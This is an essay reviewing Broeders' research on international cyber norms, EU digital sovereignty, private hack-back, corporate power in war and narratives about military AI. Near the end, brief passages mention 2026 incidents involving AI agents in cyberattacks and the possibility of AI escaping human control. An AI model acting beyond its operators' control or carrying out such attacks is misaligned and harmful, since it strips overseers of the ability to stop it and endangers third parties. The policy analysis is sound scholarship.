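The UN debate began in 1998, when Russia submitted a resolution on information technology and international security. Russia wanted a treaty, but the United States and its allies did not. According to *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime* (Sukumar, Broeders and Kello, 2024), they held that existing international law was enough, and the United States also wanted to keep its lead in cyberspace. The compromise was the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small group, usually of diplomats, nominated by selected governments. It met in six rounds between 2004 and 2021 and reached consensus in four. In 2013 it agreed that international law applies in cyberspace, and in 2015 it agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including one against attacks on critical infrastructure.

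A year after the 2017 round failed, the General Assembly approved two competing resolutions, an American one for another GGE and a Russian one for the OEWG. The two groups covered much the same subject, but the new GGE had 25 members, while every UN member state could join the OEWG. This let Russia present itself as the champion of countries that the GGE had left out. Broeders and van den Berg (2020), in *Governing Cyberspace*, a volume they edited, called the situation "Mutually Assured Diplomacy". They expected both groups to succeed or both to fail, because if one camp wrecked the other's process, its rival would probably retaliate. Both groups adopted reports by consensus in 2021.

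*The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core* (Broeders, 2021), written during the talks, examined whether the two groups were willing and able to deal with threats to the core and with foreign interference in elections. Both problems usually fall below the threshold of armed conflict, where states disagree most about the rules. States disagreed, for example, over a word in an early draft of the OEWG report, which called the core's infrastructure "supranational" at Singapore's suggestion. Broeders took this to mean a special category that all states would share responsibility for protecting. The United States, Estonia, France and Japan objected that the word implied an authority above the state, although the infrastructure stands on national territory. France objected despite having launched the Paris Call, so even the norm's supporters were unwilling to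 give up their claims to sovereignty.

A second OEWG worked from 2021 to 2025, this time without a parallel GGE. UN members had already approved a permanent "Programme of Action" to follow it, but left the details to the OEWG. In its final report of July 2025, the OEWG agreed on a single permanent body open to all member states, the Global Mechanism, which was due to start work in 2026. This ends the competition between two forums, but the Global Mechanism also decides by consensus, so a determined minority can still block new rules.

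### Why the rules remain voluntary

Broeders and van den Berg look for norms in what states do as well as in the agreements they sign. If a state goes too far and nobody reacts, others learn that they can do the same. The malware NotPetya, which governments attributed to Russia, caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide, yet no state was willing to call it a violation of international law.

Powerful states want rules that constrain others but leave them free to act. The United States promoted norms at the UN while its military adopted a strategy of "defend forward", which means continuously contesting its adversaries. Smaller states more often favour clear rules, though many side with different powers on different questions. Diplomacy can still prevent some conflicts from escalating by mistake, for example through hotlines between governments, but Broeders and van den Berg point out that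 a hotline is useless when one side wants to escalate.

This helps to explain why the United States preferred voluntary norms, but not why Russia and China accepted them after asking for a treaty. Sukumar and colleagues suggest that Russia values almost any forum that limits American dominance, whether or not its decisions are binding. China expects voluntary norms to shape later rules. Voluntary norms also make it easier for countries such as India, Indonesia and South Africa to support one camp on one question and the other on the next. Private companies also run much of the infrastructure and set many of its technical standards, which governments would find hard to replace by treaty.

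Governments can agree on binding rules when the rules apply to criminals rather than to governments themselves. They had nearly finished negotiating a UN treaty on cybercrime when the article appeared, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. The GGE's norms, by contrast, concern what states do to one another.

### How far existing law protects the core

In *Core concerns*, Broeders and Sukumar review existing international law and find that it gives the internet's public core only patchy protection. The ban on the use of force could apply if an attack on the DNS caused deaths or widespread physical damage, but so far the internet has had enough spare capacity to prevent such harm.

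The rule of non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another in matters that the other may decide freely, such as elections. If one country used BGP to reroute votes that another country's citizens abroad had cast online, the second country would have a strong case under this rule. But no single state governs the core as a whole, so it is unclear whether a state could treat an attack on the core as interference in its own affairs, even if the core's servers were on its territory.

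Some governments believe that states must also stop harmful operations that others launch from their territory. The United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand dispute that such a duty exists in cyberspace. Broeders and Sukumar also see a risk in the duty, because a state that must police the infrastructure on its soil has a stronger claim to control that infrastructure. They conclude that the norm's value has so far been political rather than legal.

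The war in Ukraine has involved both attacks on the core and restraint. Russia redirected internet traffic from occupied areas through its own networks. Ukraine asked ICANN, the organisation that manages domain names, to revoke Russian domains such as .ru, and asked the European address registry RIPE NCC to withdraw addresses from its Russian members. Both refused. The EU and the G7 also made exceptions for internet access in their sanctions. Most of the attacks on the core caused no serious disruption, which makes the case for new law look less urgent. Broeders and Sukumar respond that Ukraine was unusually well connected, that other countries may be less resilient, and that political restraint disappears more easily than a legal duty. This is a good reason to prepare rules, although it concerns a disaster that has not yet happened.

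### The silence about espionage

A voluntary norm depends on other states objecting when someone breaks it. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) reported from a workshop that states reveal too little about their behaviour for anyone to measure their compliance with cyber norms. Katagiri (2021), in *Why international law and norms do little in preventing non-state cyber attacks*, mainly blames the failure to deal with individual hackers, technology firms and other non-state actors. The GCSC's wording formally addresses this problem, because it covers such actors and the states that knowingly let them operate. The lack of transparency is harder to remedy. Broeders and Sukumar argue that an explicit norm at least gives others the language to condemn a violation.

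States seldom use that language, and Broeders made their silence the subject of his inaugural lecture at Leiden University, *The spy elephant in the room*, on 31 March 2023. He said that after a major act of sabotage, governments express disapproval but do not mention which norms or laws it violated, or that an intelligence service was behind it. His claim about intelligence services is too sweeping, because governments did attribute NotPetya to Russian military intelligence. But they did not say which norms or laws NotPetya violated, and without a named rule, other states cannot tell what they are supposed to refrain from.

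Broeders argues that large countries benefit from this ambiguity as long as they have better capabilities than others, and become interested in rules only once they are victims themselves. Small countries such as the Netherlands have more to gain from predictability. Yet Sukumar and colleagues note that small countries also keep quiet at the UN, because they heed the wishes of powerful allies.

In 2015 Broeders favoured the public core norm partly because it avoided trying to regulate intelligence agencies directly, which he thought sovereignty would make impossible. The versions of the norm that spread did not restrict most spying. By 2023 he wanted an open discussion of espionage itself, and in 2024 he published an article on breaking the "legal and diplomatic silence". He wants to start by clarifying the concepts, for instance whether an operation like NotPetya is permissible espionage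 at all, and he expects international rules to take a long time. Governments may agree to protect particular targets, such as the DNS, sooner than they agree on a general rule on spying, because they can promise to leave those targets alone without admitting what their agencies do elsewhere.

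## European digital sovereignty, private companies and military AI

Broeders addressed his norms for cyberspace to governments, but companies own much of the technology that governments want to protect or control. Many of the largest companies are American. In later work he examined how this affects the EU, firms under attack and the use of AI in war.

### Europe as a rule-setter and a geopolitical power

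Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, or of the EU, to decide for itself about the digital technology it depends on. European leaders often mention it alongside strategic autonomy, the ability to act in foreign and security policy without depending on others. In *In Search of Digital Sovereignty and Strategic Autonomy* (2023), Broeders, Cristiano and Kaminska traced how such terms had entered EU policy since about 2016. They examined whether the EU could become a geopolitical power in technology and still work through rules, human rights and open markets, as it had long claimed to do.

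Broeders and his co-authors start from the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between authority, a recognised right to act, and control, which an actor can achieve by force alone. In the single market the EU has a good deal of both, because its member states have given it the power to make rules. Foreign companies follow its data protection law to keep their European customers, and many countries have passed similar laws. But in foreign and security policy, the member states have kept most of the power for themselves, and they disagree about who threatens them. The EU therefore has more geopolitical weight as a market regulator than in foreign and security policy.

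The EU sometimes uses existing law. It has fined Microsoft, Intel and Google for abusing their dominant positions, and Broeders and his co-authors see the choice of cases partly as a signal to Washington. Newer laws such as the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains large platforms, regulate markets and protect rights, but also serve as a message to American companies. The EU has also asked member states to apply security criteria in their own markets. Its 2020 guidelines on 5G networks recommended restrictions on high-risk suppliers, a clear reference to the Chinese company Huawei.

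The authors expect the most trouble with this last kind of policy, because each government decides for itself how to apply it. They warn of "strategic cacophony", in which member states act separately, and saw it beginning in the different national responses to Huawei. Gaia-X, a European data infrastructure project, was another example. Twenty-two German and French companies and organisations founded it to make Europe less dependent on American cloud providers, but within a few years the participants were quarrelling, and Microsoft and other American providers were heavily involved in its development.

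They also warn that the EU could lose credibility as a defender of free trade and an open internet. Charlene Barshefsky, a former US trade representative, had already called the EU's digital taxes and competition rules discriminatory. The evidence for cacophony is stronger than the evidence about the EU's motives. Competition authorities would probably have investigated the largest technology companies anyway, and the authors concede that established procedures leave little room for politics except in choosing cases.

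The best argument against them is that the EU cannot keep setting rules without more power of its own. A government will hesitate to enforce its law against a foreign supplier that could cut off its hospitals' data. This view gained ground in 2025 and 2026. France and Germany held a summit on European digital sovereignty in November 2025, and Internationale Politik Quarterly described a new order in which governments regard mutual dependence as a strategic weakness. According to *Autonomy through partnerships* (2026), a study by the EU's security think tank, the EUISS, the EU's digital policy abroad increasingly complements regulation with infrastructure, skills and security cooperation, because rules alone do not bring security or power.

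The EUISS also reports better coordination between the Commission, the EU's foreign policy chief and the member states. This counts against the prediction of cacophony, though governments can coordinate their strategies and still choose different suppliers. The EU's aims also still compete. IDOS (2025), a German research institute, found four narratives in EU digital policy: sovereignty, the environment, fundamental rights, and growth and competitiveness. The Commission's proposal to delay the AI Act's high-risk provisions shows how these aims can conflict, since it would give companies more time but leave citizens without those protections for longer.

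Broeders and his co-authors were right about the EU's institutional weakness, but they make power and principles look more opposed than they are. A European cloud would help the EU enforce its privacy law. Subsidies and preferences for European suppliers are harder to reconcile with free trade, so the EU has to choose where independence justifies departing from it. Seamus Allen of the Irish institute IIEA makes a similar case in *A Blueprint for a European Digital Sovereignty Strategy*, arguing that Europe can achieve sovereignty if it concentrates on a few real problems and gives up its illusions of grandeur.

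### How far a company may go against an attacker

Governments also depend on companies for cyber security, and some American companies want permission to do more than protect their own networks. Broeders (2021), in *Private active cyber defense and (international) cyber security*, reviewed seven reports on the subject by Washington think tanks and commissions, as well as a bill that members of Congress introduced in 2017 and again in 2019. Active cyber defence goes beyond passive protection. The reports usually place it on a scale like this one:

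| Type of measure | Where it takes place | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Passive defence | The company's own network | Firewalls and antivirus software |
| Light grey zone | Mostly the company's own network | "Honeypots" of fake data that lure attackers, and beacons that send information back from an attacker's network |
| Dark grey zone | Other people's computers | Taking down a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), or breaking in to recover stolen data |
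| Hacking back | The attacker's network | Disrupting or damaging the attacker's systems |

American law generally forbids a company to act outside its own network without permission. Breaking into an attacker's systems to disrupt or damage them is a further step, which nearly all the reports would leave to the state.

Broeders criticises licences for intrusive operations on other networks, but does not object to clarifying the law for measures on a company's own network. The reports explain how certification and police supervision could make intrusive operations legitimate in the United States, but offer little that would make them acceptable abroad. A company that follows an attacker cannot know in advance which country it will end up in. It may break that country's criminal law, or enter a server that belongs to a foreign intelligence service. The other government could then treat the company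 as an agent of the United States. Broeders also expects China and others to claim the same right for their own companies. Most of America's European allies had signed the Paris Call, which opposes private hacking back.

Advocates of giving companies more freedom to defend themselves argue that governments have failed to protect them. Wyatt Hoffman and Ariel Levite, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Private Sector Cyber Defense* (2017), compare the problem to piracy. When naval patrols proved insufficient, shipowners consulted their insurers and hired private security. Governments resisted at first but came to accept that private security helped deter attacks. Hoffman and Levite would make companies liable for harm to innocent third parties to give them a reason to be careful. The Heritage Foundation's *Next Steps for U.S. Cybersecurity in the Trump Administration* proposes a limited system of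 authorised active defence as an experiment that the government would monitor and adjust.

Companies have already acted in the grey zone, with mixed results. After a group based in China attacked Google in Operation Aurora, Google broke into the attackers' servers, gathered evidence and gave it to the American government. Broeders calls this a gamble that paid off. Microsoft took down at least nine botnets between 2010 and 2014, but also knocked up to five million unrelated websites offline.

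The comparison with piracy gives only limited support for letting companies strike back at hackers. A guard on a ship defends that ship against attackers he can see, which is closer to defending one's own network than to striking back. A hacker may route an attack through a hospital's computers, and a company that strikes back could damage the hospital. On the other hand, Broeders gives no example of a private operation that led to a conflict between states, so it is uncertain how large that danger is. Letting companies use beacons, under supervision and with liability for damage, would test the idea at much less risk than letting them break into foreign servers.

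### Companies with their own foreign policy

A company can also influence a war by deciding who may use its services. In *Digital corporate autonomy*, Broeders, Sukumar and colleagues (2025) criticise theories of international relations that treat companies as instruments of their home governments. They use the term "digital corporate autonomy" for the power of large technology companies to make their own political choices, whether they comply with governments, bargain with them or defy them. This power depends on infrastructure that others cannot easily replace. Informal dealings with governments increase it because they leave more room for bargaining than a treaty does.

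One of their examples is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. After Russia's invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister appealed to Musk on Twitter and two days later posted a photo of satellite dishes entering the country. The Ukrainian army came to rely on Starlink for communication at the front. That autumn, Ukrainian troops advancing into occupied territory found that Starlink stopped working beyond the front line. Around the same time, Musk refused to enable it along the coast of Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet with naval drones. He said that this would have escalated the war. In February 2023, SpaceX also limited the use of Starlink for drone strikes.

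SpaceX had meanwhile asked the US government to pay for the Ukrainian army's use of Starlink. A senior defence official recalled that the Pentagon began to panic because Musk could have turned the service off at any moment. After a public backlash, Musk appeared to withdraw the request, and the company eventually agreed to share the cost with several government agencies.

Western governments mostly welcomed the help that technology companies gave Ukraine. Broeders and his co-authors warn that this sets a precedent that will make it harder to object when a company intervenes in a conflict where right and wrong are less clear. Russia could also regard companies that store military data or protect military networks as participants in the war, and attack them.

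Other researchers, such as the political economist Cornelia Woll, put more emphasis on the power of states. In *When governments use private companies as their enforcement arm*, published by Polytechnique Insights, she focuses on companies as central instruments of rivalry between states. The other case in the 2025 article partly supports this. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an informal and secret understanding to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China. ASML said it would do only what the rules strictly required, and Chinese customers hurried to buy its older machines before the Dutch licensing rules took effect. The United States then tightened its own controls on equipment with American components. These controls also applied to ASML, so the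 company could not avoid the restrictions, although it had gained time and influence.

Corporate autonomy therefore varies by company and over time. Wang and Oberhauser (2026), in *Quasi-Sovereign Corporate Power*, attribute it to a small number of firms that control technology without a substitute. This suggests that European governments would have less to fear from a supplier's owner if they could switch to a second supplier.

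### Malware that spreads by itself

Governments have little control over some weapons once they launch them. In 2017, for example, the NotPetya cyberattack spread automatically from Ukraine to companies around the world. The law of armed conflict contains principles against such attacks. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects. Discrimination forbids attacks that strike both alike. But most cyber operations, including NotPetya, stay below the threshold at which this law applies.

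In *Limiting Viral Spread*, Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano (2021) proposed a voluntary norm, based on these principles, that states should design cyber operations so that they do not cause indiscriminate damage. A state violates the norm if it releases malware without trying to aim its payload, the part that does the harm, at a particular system. The norm does not divide targets into lawful and unlawful ones.

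Lawyers normally treat whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature and whether a soldier uses it indiscriminately as separate questions. A rifle can be aimed, but a soldier can still fire it into a crowd. The authors argue that this separation makes no sense for self-spreading malware, because its designers decide in advance how it will find victims and what it will do to them. States should therefore review the design before launch. Afterwards, investigators can examine the code to see whether the designers tried to limit the damage. They compare NotPetya with Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet also spread to many computers, but released its payload only on machines with a particular industrial configuration.

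Governments had begun to share this concern. Britain condemned NotPetya's "indiscriminate design", and Switzerland, Brazil, Ecuador and the Netherlands raised the problem during the UN talks. States could not agree on it, so it appeared in the chair's 2021 summary instead of the consensus report. The norm is weak because it limits who gets hurt by sabotage but does not define when sabotage is acceptable. It would therefore allow a carefully aimed attack on another country's power station.

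In 2021 the authors considered the debate about AI-enabled cyberattacks "relatively overhyped", because ordinary automation was enough for most attackers. That judgement now looks wrong, as the OpenAI incidents of 2026 show. AI agents also complicate the norm, because a reviewer can tell from a worm's code which systems it will damage but cannot predict every step an agent will choose. The review would have to include testing and a reliable way to stop the agent. Herpig (2025), in *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations*, already lists the lack or loss of operational control as a warning sign of an irresponsible operation.

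### Stories about military AI

Broeders also co-edited *Artificial Intelligence and International Conflict in Cyberspace* (2023) with Cristiano and three others. *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays that grew out of a seminar in The Hague in May 2024, examines the stories people tell about AI and war. The introduction, by Broeders, Raluca Csernatoni and Lise Andersen, describes a utopian story in which AI makes warfare fast and precise, and an apocalyptic one in which machines wipe out humanity. Both make AI look like an unstoppable, almost divine force. The three authors argue that this hides the choices of the people who build and buy AI, and the gains of technology companies, investors and armed forces.

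In another essay, Marijn Hoijtink writes about Ukraine as a "laboratory" for new weapons. She argues that armies and start-ups accept failure as a step towards progress, so hardly any failure counts against the experiment, and war itself becomes an opportunity for testing. Ingvild Bode, in a separate essay, shares the WRR's doubt that a human "in the loop" guarantees control. Software that recommends targets can analyse more data than any officer, but it leaves out context and influences the officer's judgement. A person who is supposed to be accountable for a strike needs the time, information and authority to refuse it.

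Jon Lindsay draws on Homer's *Iliad* to argue that anger, grief and rivalry will shape how soldiers use AI, since the technology still depends on human judgement. In her own essay, Csernatoni describes an "AI Empire" of states and technology companies, and calls fears of imminent superintelligence speculative. Elke Schwarz writes that technology executives who predict salvation or doom resemble prophets, and that their claim to special knowledge of the future gives them political power and stifles open debate.

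These essays are a useful warning about claims that military AI is inevitable. Governments decide whether to buy a targeting system, and a company that says such systems will spread regardless has an interest in being believed. The WRR called for demystifying AI out of a similar concern. But most of the evidence consists of statements by executives and officials. It shows that they make such claims and can profit from them, but not how much the claims have changed military purchasing.

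A story that serves someone's interests can still describe a real risk. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but houses do burn down. Whether AI could escape human control depends on how systems behave in tests and in use, and the incidents of 2026 make it harder to dismiss the danger as a story told by AI companies. Warnings also do not always stifle debate, since many people who fear a catastrophe want governments to restrict the companies that build AI. Asking who gains from a claim is the strongest part of the critique of myths, but the answer is not evidence that the claim is false.

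### International talks on military AI

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement before the convention's 2026 review conference, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. The group works by consensus, as the UN groups on cyberspace do. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that operate without human control, but the talks had not produced one by the start of that year.

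The decision-support software that Bode describes mostly falls outside these talks, because a human still orders the attack. Governments discuss it at a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands launched in The Hague in 2023. The United States and China both supported that summit's call to action. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of voluntary principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them.
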